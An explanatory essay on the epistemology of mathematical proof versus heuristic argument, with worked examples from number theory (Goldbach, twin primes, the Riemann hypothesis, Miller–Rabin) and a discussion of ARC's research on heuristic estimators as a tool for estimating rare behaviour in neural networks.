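# Heuristic Arguments and Mathematical Proofs: A Difference in Kind or in Degree?

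## Proofs, heuristic arguments and two senses of certainty

A mathematical proof is an argument whose conclusion must be true if the statements it starts from are true. A heuristic argument gives reason to believe a conclusion without guaranteeing it, even if everything it starts from is true. Mathematicians publish proofs, and they rely on heuristic arguments to decide which unproved statements to believe and which ones deserve years of work. Some philosophers and mathematicians hold that proofs differ in kind from heuristic arguments, while others place good heuristic arguments on the same scale of reliability as proofs, with proofs at the far end. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because researchers sometimes defend claims about the safety of AI systems with theorems and sometimes with chains of plausible statements.

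### The basic terms

A premise is a statement that an argument assumes and does not itself establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives this example of an argument: every even number above 2 is composite (it has a divisor other than 1 and itself), 1058 is even and above 2, so 1058 is composite. "1058 is even" is one of its premises. The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are all true. It is also sound, which means that it is valid and its premises are all true. An argument with a false premise can be valid but not sound. For example, "Every odd number above 2 is prime; 9 is an odd number above 2; so 9 is prime" is valid, but its first premise is false, and so is its conclusion, because 9 is divisible by 3.

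On a loose reading of "cannot", any argument that concludes with a mathematical truth is valid, because a mathematical truth could not have been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes" as valid in this sense, though with a large gap between premise and conclusion. By that standard, an argument for an unproved conjecture would be valid if the conjecture happened to be true, which doesn't help anyone trying to find out whether it is. The useful reading is stricter and requires the premises themselves to rule out a false conclusion.

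An axiom is a premise from which a theory starts, such as "adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged". A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact symbolic language, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is very short. Write S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first turns S0 + 0 into S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0. A reader can check this proof just by comparing symbols.

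Mathematicians almost always publish informal proofs, which are written in ordinary language and leave some steps to the reader, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b)". On a common view, an informal proof stands in for a formal proof that somebody could write out.

For heuristic arguments, Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, borrows a pattern from the study of everyday argument: as a rule, if P then Q; P; so presumably Q. For example, as a rule a prime number is odd; the number on this card is prime; so presumably it is odd. The argument is defeasible, meaning that further true information can overturn it even if every premise still stands. Suppose we learn that the number is smaller than 3. Then it must be 2, so the conclusion is false, although both premises still hold. A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it,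 expressed as a probability. A credence of 0.99 that the number is odd might be reasonable before we learn the extra fact, but afterwards it should be 0.

### Euclid's primes and Goldbach's even numbers

Euclid proved, around 300 BC, that there are infinitely many primes. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1, and call the result N. Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so some prime q divides N. But q is not on the list, since dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So the list was missing a prime. It could have been any finite list, and therefore no finite list contains all the primes. Starting from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the recipe gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and both of those are new. (N itself need not be prime, a point on which readers often go wrong.)

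This argument leaves no question open about very large numbers, because it doesn't check the primes one at a time and applies to a list of a trillion primes as well as to a list of six. It could still be wrong if a premise is false or a reader has misjudged a step. Only one premise seems to need defending, that N has a prime divisor. The smallest divisor of N above 1 must be prime, because any smaller factor of it above 1 would also divide N. This defence relies on the ordinary axioms of arithmetic.

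Goldbach's conjecture concerns the same numbers but has a very different history. It dates from letters that Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler exchanged in 1742, and it states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7, and 28 is 5 + 23. The conjecture is still open, despite recent advances in number theory. On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, using an internal AI model, had produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a far-reaching conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Tao did not list Goldbach's conjecture among the results, and Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age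 of Artificial Intelligence*, still treated it as a conjecture on 4 December.

Goldbach's conjecture is unproved, but Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception. They published this result in 2014, and it was still the record in September 2026, according to *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). Llorente-Saguer's own program, which covers a smaller range, shows how such a search works. For each even number n, it tries the primes p in ascending order and stops as soon as n − p is also prime. Across a million consecutive even numbers starting at 10¹², the program needed about fifteen tries on average. The largest p needed for any even number below 10¹³ is only 3,917, for n = 8,342,945,544,436.

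Each of these checks is a small proof. Together they prove the theorem that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. The step from this theorem to all even numbers is heuristic, since the search does not rule out an exception at the next even number.

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought mathematics was poor ground for this sort of inference, because a number's position in the series affects its properties in a way that a stone's position in space does not. The logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number, is a well-known case that supports his view. The estimate is never too low up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, if not before. Anyone who had trusted a search as long as the Goldbach one would have wrongly concluded that the estimate is never too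 low. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page by plusbeauxjours, gives both results and lists the papers behind them.

The philosopher Alan Baker takes the worry further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a number "minute" if people can write it in ordinary decimal notation with simple exponents, and points out that every case anyone has checked is minute. The supporting example was a bound, too large for that notation, on where the prime estimate first fails. That bound mattered only if the Riemann hypothesis was false. Alpöge's proof of the generalized hypothesis, which includes the ordinary one, therefore rules out the example, though the more modest warning from 10³¹⁶ still holds.

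Goldbach's conjecture has better evidence than a large number of successes. In 1894 Georg Cantor published a table of how many ways each even number up to 1,000 splits into two primes. The number 10 has two (3 + 7 and 5 + 5). Even numbers around 100,000 have at least 500. The conjecture fails only if the count is zero for some even number, and the counts are closest to zero among the small numbers, which people have already checked. The sample is therefore biased, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the bias runs against the conjecture. This is a good reply to Frege, at least for this case, and it helps explain how G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood could write in 1922 that "there is no reasonable doubt that the theorem is correct". But it is a heuristic argument, like the one it supports, because a rising trend in the counts does not prove that none of them is ever zero.

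### What one new fact can do

Logicians describe valid argument as monotonic, meaning that adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. If the conclusion is true in every situation where premises A and B are both true, it is also true in every situation where A, B and some further statement C are all true, because A and B are both true in those situations too.

This holds even if C is absurd. If we add to Euclid's premises the statement that there are exactly ten primes, his argument that there are infinitely many is still valid, but it is no longer sound, because one of its premises is now false. A critic who rejects Euclid's conclusion has to reject one of the original premises or find a bad step, and a bad step would mean that the argument was never valid.

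New knowledge can still do something for a valid argument, namely settle its premises. In 1924 Hardy and Littlewood showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture are rare: among the even numbers up to X there are at most about as many as the square root of X. For a century this was a valid argument with a premise that nobody could prove. Alpöge's proof did not alter a single step of it, and the rarity of exceptions now follows without the "if". (Rare is not the same as absent, so Goldbach's conjecture itself stays open.)

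One additional fact could overturn the argument from the Goldbach search. If some even number beyond 4 × 10¹⁸ were not the sum of two primes, the conclusion would be false even though all two billion billion checks would still be correct.

We can easily make the search argument valid by adding the premise "if there is no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, there is none at all". The conclusion then follows as strictly as Euclid's does, but nobody should feel any more confident in it, because all the doubt about the old step now applies to the new premise. This move is easy to spot here but much harder to spot in a long argument with technical vocabulary, where a flawless derivation may depend on an assumption that nobody has good reason to accept.

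### The argument and the person who reads it

Whether proofs and heuristic arguments differ in kind or in degree is two questions. The first is about the argument as an abstract object, made up of premises, a conclusion and the relation between them. The second is about how much confidence a fallible person may draw from the argument.

Considered as abstract objects, proofs and heuristic arguments differ in kind. An argument is either valid or not, and more evidence does not bring it closer to being valid. If somebody extended the Goldbach search to 4 × 10³⁰, infinitely many even numbers would still be unchecked. Aberdein found that some expert essays in a collection on famous open problems called the evidence for unproved statements "massive" or "overwhelming". Some of that evidence consists of proofs of weaker statements, but the numerical evidence, Aberdein writes, differs from proof "in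 kind, rather than degree".

A person can reasonably be more confident in an unproved conjecture than in something they have proved. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper has proved what the product is if every digit is right. But people make mistakes when they carry, so a sensible credence in the answer might be 0.9. The same person could reasonably have a credence above 0.99 in Goldbach's conjecture. Euler told Goldbach in 1742 that he regarded it as completely certain, although he could not prove it. Measured by credence, then, the difference between a conjecture and a proof is one of degree. David Hume went further and held that, for anyone who can make mistakes, all proof reduces to probability.

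Aberdein's distinction between derivations and proofs shows how both answers can be right. A derivation, which logicians call a formal proof, is a mathematical object. A proof, in Aberdein's sense, is an act that particular people carry out at a particular time for a mathematical audience, so it is subject to errors by its writers and readers in a way that a derivation is not.

Using a computer does not remove this kind of doubt. Llorente-Saguer had to correct two faults in how the parallel parts of the search program worked together, withdraw some of the timing results and run the whole range again. The program does not store a certificate for each number, so the only way to check its result is to repeat the computation. Axioms can also be doubted. The parallel postulate of Euclid's geometry seemed self-evident until the early nineteenth century, when mathematicians worked out geometries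 without it. Bertrand Russell suggested that "2 + 2 = 4" is more evident than any axiom from which logicians derive it, so the sum supports the axiom at least as much as the axiom supports the sum. Scientists support theories in much the same way, which is not deductive.

Someone who thinks the difference is one of kind can answer that the doubts are about different things. Doubt about Euclid's proof is mostly doubt that readers have checked it correctly, and it shrinks quickly as more people go over the same ten lines. With Goldbach's conjecture, the doubt is whether some even number that hasn't been searched is a counterexample, so rechecking the search doesn't reduce it. This seems right, and it means that two people with the same credence may need quite different things to raise it. But a credence of 0.99 is equally high whether it comes from a proof or a search.

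Four questions keep these matters apart, and they apply just as well to arguments that have nothing to do with numbers.

1. Do the premises guarantee the conclusion? This is a question about the argument alone, and the answer is yes or no.
2. Can new facts overturn it while every premise stands? If they can, it helps to know which facts would do it and how likely they are to turn up.
3. Can a mechanical procedure check it? A program can check every line of a formal proof. It can also check every case in the Goldbach search, but not the step from those cases to all even numbers.
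4. Where does doubt remain? It may lie in a premise, in a step or in whoever did the checking. It may also lie in the wording, if the statement somebody proved is not quite the one that people wanted to know about.

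## The heuristic estimate of how many twin primes there are

The argument from the Goldbach search extrapolates from checked cases to unchecked ones. Mathematicians also use another kind of heuristic argument, which needs no checked cases. They start from theorems and calculate an answer, much as they would in a proof, except that at some point they assume two things are unrelated because nobody has a reason to think otherwise. The standard example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs.

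### Deriving the estimate

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the twin prime estimate to introduce its subject. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The estimate begins with the prime number theorem, proved in 1896. According to the theorem, about one in every ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 is prime.

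Now pick a number x at random between 1 and N. The chance that x is prime is about 1/ln N, and the chance that x + 2 is prime is about the same. What we want is the chance that both are prime, and that is extremely hard to calculate. If the two events had nothing to do with each other, we could multiply:

1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)²

There are N choices of x, so we expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. For one million, this gives 5,239.

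The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until we find a reason to think otherwise. This presumption is also common outside mathematics, and it can mislead. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a patient with a 0.1% chance of having a disease, who takes a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A positive result raises the chance to about 1%. If a second test of the same quality is also positive, treating the two tests as independent raises the chance to about 9%. But if the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first, its result adds no information and the chance is still about 1%.

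The estimate N/(ln N)² grows without limit as N grows. We get from this to the conjecture by applying the presumption again, this time to the pairs. If each possible pair is independent of all the others, then infinitely many pairs occur with probability 1, just as a coin tossed forever comes up heads infinitely often.

However, x and x + 2 are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, both numbers are odd, so x + 2 is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. We can correct for this by taking each small prime in turn and comparing the probability that it divides neither number with the probability if they were independent.

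- For the prime 2, independence gives a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 2. The true chance is 1/2, so we multiply the estimate by 2.
- For the prime 3, independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But x and x + 2 both escape division by 3 only if x leaves remainder 2, which happens one time in three. We multiply by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, which is 3/4.
- For the prime 5, the same calculation gives 3/5 ÷ 16/25, or 15/16.

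The factors approach 1, and their product converges to about 1.32. The corrected estimate is therefore 1.32 × N/(ln N)², about 30% higher. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters in the long run.

The true number of twin prime pairs below one million is 8,169.

| Method | Pairs below one million | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N/(ln N)² | 5,239 | 36% too low |
| The same, times 1.32 | 6,917 | 15% too low |
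| Actual share of primes, squared, times 1.32 | 8,136 | 0.4% too low |

The third row removes an error unrelated to independence. The formula 1/ln N slightly understates how common primes are below a million. It implies about 72,400 primes, while plusbeauxjours gives the actual count as 78,498. With the true share, independence alone predicts 6,162 pairs. The actual number is 1.326 times that, which agrees very well with the correction of 1.320 worked out from small primes without counting any twin primes.

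The estimate can be far off over a short range. The simple formula predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. Christiano and colleagues attribute such errors to chance, which their probabilities take into account. They distinguish this from a second kind of uncertainty, which their probabilities leave out: someone might notice a connection between x and x + 2 that changes the estimate altogether.

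### The pairs x and x + 1

The first derivation applies equally to pairs of neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, that are both prime. Each number is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N, and we know of no connection between the two, so we multiply their chances. We would then expect 5,239 pairs below one million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all.

The only neighbouring numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The argument therefore fails, even though the prime number theorem and the arithmetic are both correct. Applying the correction for small primes would have revealed the mistake. Its first factor, which doubles the estimate for twin primes, is 0 here because the chance that neither x nor x + 1 is divisible by 2 is 0, so the whole estimate is 0.

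Nobody would overlook even numbers, but Christiano and colleagues give another example in which the missing fact is much harder to see. Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles finished proving in the 1990s, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. A heuristic argument treats being a sum of two nth powers and being an nth power as independent, and adds up the chances of a solution over all values of a. For n = 4 it gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists, and checking small cases soon lowers that further. For n = 3 the expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the argument assigns probability 1 to a solution existing. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none.

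Finding no solutions up to a million is only mild evidence of a mistake, because it would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The main problem is an algebraic identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Further analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew the identity centuries before Wiles's proof, but even a careful person might not notice it.

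Nobody has found a fact like this for twin primes or proved that none exists. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap of at most 70,000,000 separates infinitely many pairs of primes. James Maynard lowered this bound to 600, and the Polymath collaboration lowered it to 246, where it stayed for about twelve years. In the summer of 2026, *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered it to 240. Within days, Weijie Su of OpenAI reached 186 using an internal version of GPT-6 Astra.

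The conjecture needs a gap of 2, and getting there is harder than it looks from the numbers. Su told Han Yangmei (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the new bound does not remove the fundamental obstacle. All of these results rely on sieves, methods for filtering out numbers with small divisors. A sieve has great trouble telling numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, so it struggles to separate a prime from a product of two primes. Mathematicians call this the parity barrier. Even on a strong unproved assumption about how primes are distributed, sieves have brought the gap down only to 6. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, wrote in October that picking out pairs of primes exactly would take information "well beyond our reach". The twin prime conjecture was still open in early December 2026.

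### Proof verifiers and heuristic estimators

Logicians long ago defined formal proofs precisely enough for a program to check them. Christiano and colleagues ask whether arguments like the twin prime estimate can be defined as precisely.

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof. It returns "true" if the proof establishes the statement, "false" if the proof refutes it, and a question mark otherwise. For the twin prime conjecture, every verifier still returns a question mark. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that would always return a number between 0 and 1 as its best estimate of the probability that the statement is true. It would have a default estimate before being given any arguments. Given the argument above, it should assign the twin prime conjecture a probability close to 1, and move away from that only if a further argument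 undermines the independence assumption.

The estimator takes a set of arguments, whereas the verifier takes a single proof. One proof settles a question, so no other is needed. A heuristic argument may have to be weighed against an opposing one, and an estimator that used only one of them could easily give a misleading estimate.

The definition extends from statements to quantities, such as the number of twin primes below a million. Ẽ(X) is the estimate of a quantity X given the arguments the estimator has received. Christiano and colleagues want Ẽ to have six properties.

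1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any constants a and b.
3. The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps Ẽ(X) at or above 0, whatever else the estimator receives.
4. An argument that has no bearing on X leaves Ẽ(X) unchanged.
5. Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
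6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that has all six properties, although they look modest. One simple estimator is the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved for X. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove which. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0, so their true sum is 1, and the second property fails.

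The fourth and sixth properties are also less exact than they look, because nobody has precisely defined what it means for an argument to have "no bearing" on something, or for there to be "a reason to think" that two things are related. Most of the difficulty is in these two phrases, since a human reader supplies their meaning without noticing.

### When a valid argument makes the estimate worse

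Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out a natural seventh property, that each new argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator could have it.

Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we have no evidence about which. The best guess for each is 0, so the best guess for A + B + C is also 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the best guess for the sum rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so updating correctly on a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

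A proof verifier cannot make this mistake. Given the proof that A = 1, it accepts that A = 1 but still returns a question mark for the sum.

Bad luck skews the estimate in the example, but a dishonest person could skew it deliberately by looking for true facts that push it in a chosen direction and omitting the others. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who tried this would usually succeed. So it matters who selected the arguments and why, which is never relevant when checking a proof, even one by someone with a strong interest in the result. This seems to be a real difference between the two kinds of argument that a credence alone doesn't show.

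### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues study the problem in a simpler setting than number theory, that of circuits. A circuit is a fixed recipe for combining bits (values that are 0 or 1). The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. The obvious method is to go through the circuit gate by gate, treating each gate's two inputs as independent.

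Their example has three input bits and a true answer of 2/8. The following wiring, with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, gives the same figures.

- Two OR gates compute "z₁ or z₂" and "z₂ or z₃". Each outputs 1 with probability 3/4.
- One XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, compares z₁ with z₃. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2.
- Two AND gates each combine one of the OR gates with that XOR gate. Each outputs 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.
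- A final XOR gate compares the two AND gates.

The circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which is 25%. If the AND gates were independent, exactly one of them would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, which is 30/64, or about 47%. The estimate is correct for every gate before the last. It fails at the last gate because the two AND gates share an input, so they output the same value much more often than independent gates would, and the last gate outputs 1 only when their outputs differ.

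A circuit with 256 inputs has too many cases to list, unlike the example with eight, so a good estimator would have to track the correlations that matter and ignore the rest. Christiano and colleagues' best attempt is given advice about which correlations to track, but they report that it often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

### Why an AI safety group wants this

A neural network is a very large circuit that works with ordinary numbers instead of bits. There are two familiar ways to find out how often a given network will do something harmful. One is to run it on many random inputs and count. This is reliable for common behaviour but nearly useless for rare behaviour, because telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take around 2²⁵⁶ trials. The other is to prove something about the network, which Christiano and colleagues expect to be impossible for the questions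 that matter most (a later section discusses proposals to verify AI systems). A heuristic estimator would be a third way.

An example with billiard balls shows why they are pessimistic about proofs. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless table, moving in random directions, and we want the chance that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. If we treat the balls as independent of each other, the answer is almost exactly 50%, and the same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules. Everyone already believes such an estimate, but to prove it accurate, one would have to rule out every way in which the particles might organise themselves, which for a large enough physical system includes the evolution of life.

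A thousand successful trials are strong evidence that a circuit nearly always outputs 1, and Christiano and colleagues grant that they are more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion. But the trials don't show why the circuit does this, which is another reason, separate from rare events, to want a heuristic argument. Neyman's thesis connects this with anomaly detection, which aims to notice when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

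In 2025 ARC proposed a no-coincidence principle, a precise version of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and for a random circuit each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We therefore expect about 2ⁿ such inputs, or around a million for n = 20, so a circuit with none would be an astonishing coincidence. ARC conjectured that every circuit with none has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it was given. The explanation need not be a proof, because the program may sometimes accept a circuit that does have such inputs. The conjecture is only that these explanations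 exist, and it doesn't provide a way to find them.

In 2025, Neyman and colleagues added a broader conjecture that for any method of estimation, there is another that works from the structure of the system and does at least as well. The first clear success came in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The paper deals with multilayer perceptrons, the simplest standard kind of neural network, before training, when their internal numbers are still random. ARC's method estimates their average output without running them on any samples, and it reaches a given accuracy with substantially less computation than sampling. The paper supports this with both theory and experiments.

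This is progress on a problem that looked rather hopeless in 2022. But untrained networks are the easy case for the presumption of independence, because their weights are random and unrelated to each other. Training creates correlations inside a network, and a safety researcher needs to know about them.

### How heuristic arguments have fared

The two kinds of heuristic argument disagree about Euler's conjecture of 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Searching would have supported the conjecture for a very long time, because the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The argument from the presumption of independence, which doesn't involve checking cases, predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. In 1988 Noam Elkies showed that solutions do exist, as this argument predicts.

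The logarithmic integral is a similar case. Every value anyone had computed overestimated the number of primes, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate must sometimes be too low. His theorem refutes extrapolation from a table, though it is often cited as a warning against heuristic reasoning in general. The error in the estimate is a steady upward bias plus an infinite series of waves. If the waves are independent, enough of them must sometimes line up to overcome the bias. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak used an assumption of this kind, together with the Riemann hypothesis, to calculate that the estimate is too low for about one part in four million of the numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, which explains why no table ever showed it.

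Helmut Maier's theorem of 1985 gave a much stronger reason to doubt this kind of heuristic. In 1936 Harald Cramér had proposed modeling the primes as a random set that includes each number x above 2 with probability 1/ln x. On this approach, a statement that is almost certainly true of the random set is probably true of the primes. One such statement concerns stretches of numbers that start at x and have length (ln x)³, which is about 12 million near 10¹⁰⁰. In Cramér's model, the percentage difference between the actual and expected number of primes in such a stretch shrinks toward zero as x grows. Maier proved that this is false for the real primes. However large x gets, some stretches have more primes than expected by at least a fixed percentage, and others have fewer by at least a fixed percentage.

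The cause is divisibility by small primes, as with x and x + 1. Cramér's random set is as likely to contain even numbers as odd ones, which everybody knew was false of the primes. Experts wrongly judged that this wouldn't matter for stretches of this length. Mathematicians still use the model but, as Christiano and colleagues note, only for "global" questions, and they decide informally which questions count as global.

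The Riemann hypothesis is the great success of heuristic argument. Scientific American's *Do you think the Riemann Hypothesis is true?*, a page from before the proof, reports that most mathematicians believed the hypothesis. One reason, besides the computed cases, was an argument from coin tosses. A number scores +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number of different primes is odd, and 0 if any prime divides it twice. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the running total of these scores up to N grows hardly faster than √N. The total for N coin tosses, with heads as +1 and tails as −1, is also typically around √N. So if the scores behave like independent tosses, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

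The same comparison with coin tosses also gave the right answer to a harder question. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the running total never exceeds √N, and every computed value agreed. A running total of coin tosses does exceed √N from time to time, so the heuristic argument suggested that the conjecture was false despite the computed values. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

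Alpöge's proof followed in November 2026. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as 17 million lines of code and certifies that it is correct. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but dismissed it as unreadable after it passed 250,000 pages. Anyone can follow the coin-toss argument in a few minutes, and it gives some idea of why the hypothesis should be true. The proof removes all reasonable doubt but so far explains very little. This contrast clearly illustrates Christiano and colleagues' 2022 argument that certainty and explanation are separate virtues.

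Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument from independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they can't rule out equally convincing arguments for false statements. Successes like the Riemann hypothesis are also easier to remember than abandoned conjectures.

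Cryptography relies on heuristic arguments with much higher stakes. Nobody has proved that the codes protecting ordinary internet traffic are hard to break. A proof for the usual kinds of code would settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Designers rely instead on the failure of many experts to find an attack, and on the presumption that the output of a good cipher or scrambling function has no usable relation to its input. For SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, Christiano and colleagues use that presumption to estimate a 63% chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. They remark that any argument for noticeably revising such estimates would be a major development in codebreaking.

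MD5, an older function of the same kind, shows how the presumption can fail. Ronald Rivest designed it in 1991. Its output is 128 bits long, so if the outputs for different inputs were unrelated, finding two inputs with the same output would take around 2⁶⁴ tries. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced that they had found such pairs, and in 2005 Wang and Hongbo Yu published the method, which needs far fewer tries. It uses two inputs that differ in a few bits, chosen so that the differences cancel out inside the function. Contrary to the presumption, the outputs for such inputs are closely related. Nobody had proved that MD5 was secure, so the discovery did not show any earlier theorem to be false.

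### How much of the argument is deduction?

Christiano and colleagues claim that the presumption of independence is the only heuristic step in their examples and that everything else is deductively valid. If they are right, the twin prime argument is deductive except for one step, so it might seem to differ only slightly from a proof.

The claim holds for the arithmetic, since the prime number theorem is proved and the multiplications are correct. But the weak step, the assumption of independence, is false if read literally. "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent only if multiplying their probabilities gives the right answer, and below one million it doesn't. Adding independence as a premise would therefore make the argument valid, but with a false premise. The argument actually uses a rule for what to guess when we know nothing better. Because that rule refers to what we know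 as well as to the primes, discovering a new fact can defeat the argument.

A second difficulty is deciding where to apply the rule. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it or, equivalently, if no prime up to its square root does, and a proof could use either test. We can estimate the share of primes near one million by treating divisibility by each prime as independent and multiplying the chances. Using all the primes below a million gives about 1 in 25, while using only those up to 1,000 gives about 1 in 12. The true share is 1 in 14. Christiano and colleagues do get the right formula, by using their own estimate in place of the actual smaller primes. The deductive steps are valid in all three versions, so they don't help us choose between them.

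A defender can fairly reply that the first answer ignores a correlation. No number below a million is divisible by two different primes above 1,000, because their product would be too large. Once we notice this, the rule tells us to revise the estimate. Christiano and colleagues hold more generally that whenever such an estimate fails, somebody has overlooked an argument that would have corrected it. But we knew to look for the correlation here because we already knew the answer was 1 in 14. For a rare failure in a neural network, nobody has the true figure to compare with, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two, or a thousand, would look as plausible as a correct one.

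## Primality tests with a known chance of error

Some arguments that fall short of proof have a known limit on their chance of error, which an estimate like the one for twin primes lacks. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, which programmers use to find large primes for encryption. Gary Miller devised the central calculation in 1976, and in 1980 Michael Rabin added random choices and proved a limit on how often the test goes wrong. After fifty rounds, that limit is below one in 10³⁰. Mathematicians still do not count a number that passes the test as proved prime, and philosophers disagree about whether they have a good reason.

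### Testing 561

The test relies on two facts about any prime n above 2. Fermat's little theorem states that if n does not divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Also, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. (If x² leaves remainder 1, then n divides x² − 1, which is (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors.)

To test an odd number n, we go through these steps.

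1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd, and call that odd number d.
2. Pick a number a, the base, at random between 2 and n − 2.
3. Find the remainder of aᵈ on division by n. Keep squaring and taking remainders until the exponent reaches (n − 1)/2.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or if n − 1 appears anywhere in the list, n passes the round. Otherwise n is composite.

A prime n always passes. The square of the last number in the list has the same remainder as aⁿ⁻¹, which is 1, so the last number is 1 or n − 1. If it is 1, the same reasoning applies to the number before it, and so on back to the start.

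For n = 561, n − 1 is 560 = 16 × 35, so d is 35. With base 2, the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The list doesn't start with 1 or contain 560, so 561 is composite. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1 although 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 without dividing either factor, which no prime can do. The factorization is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's theorem alone would not have shown that 561 is composite, because 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, just as it would for a prime.

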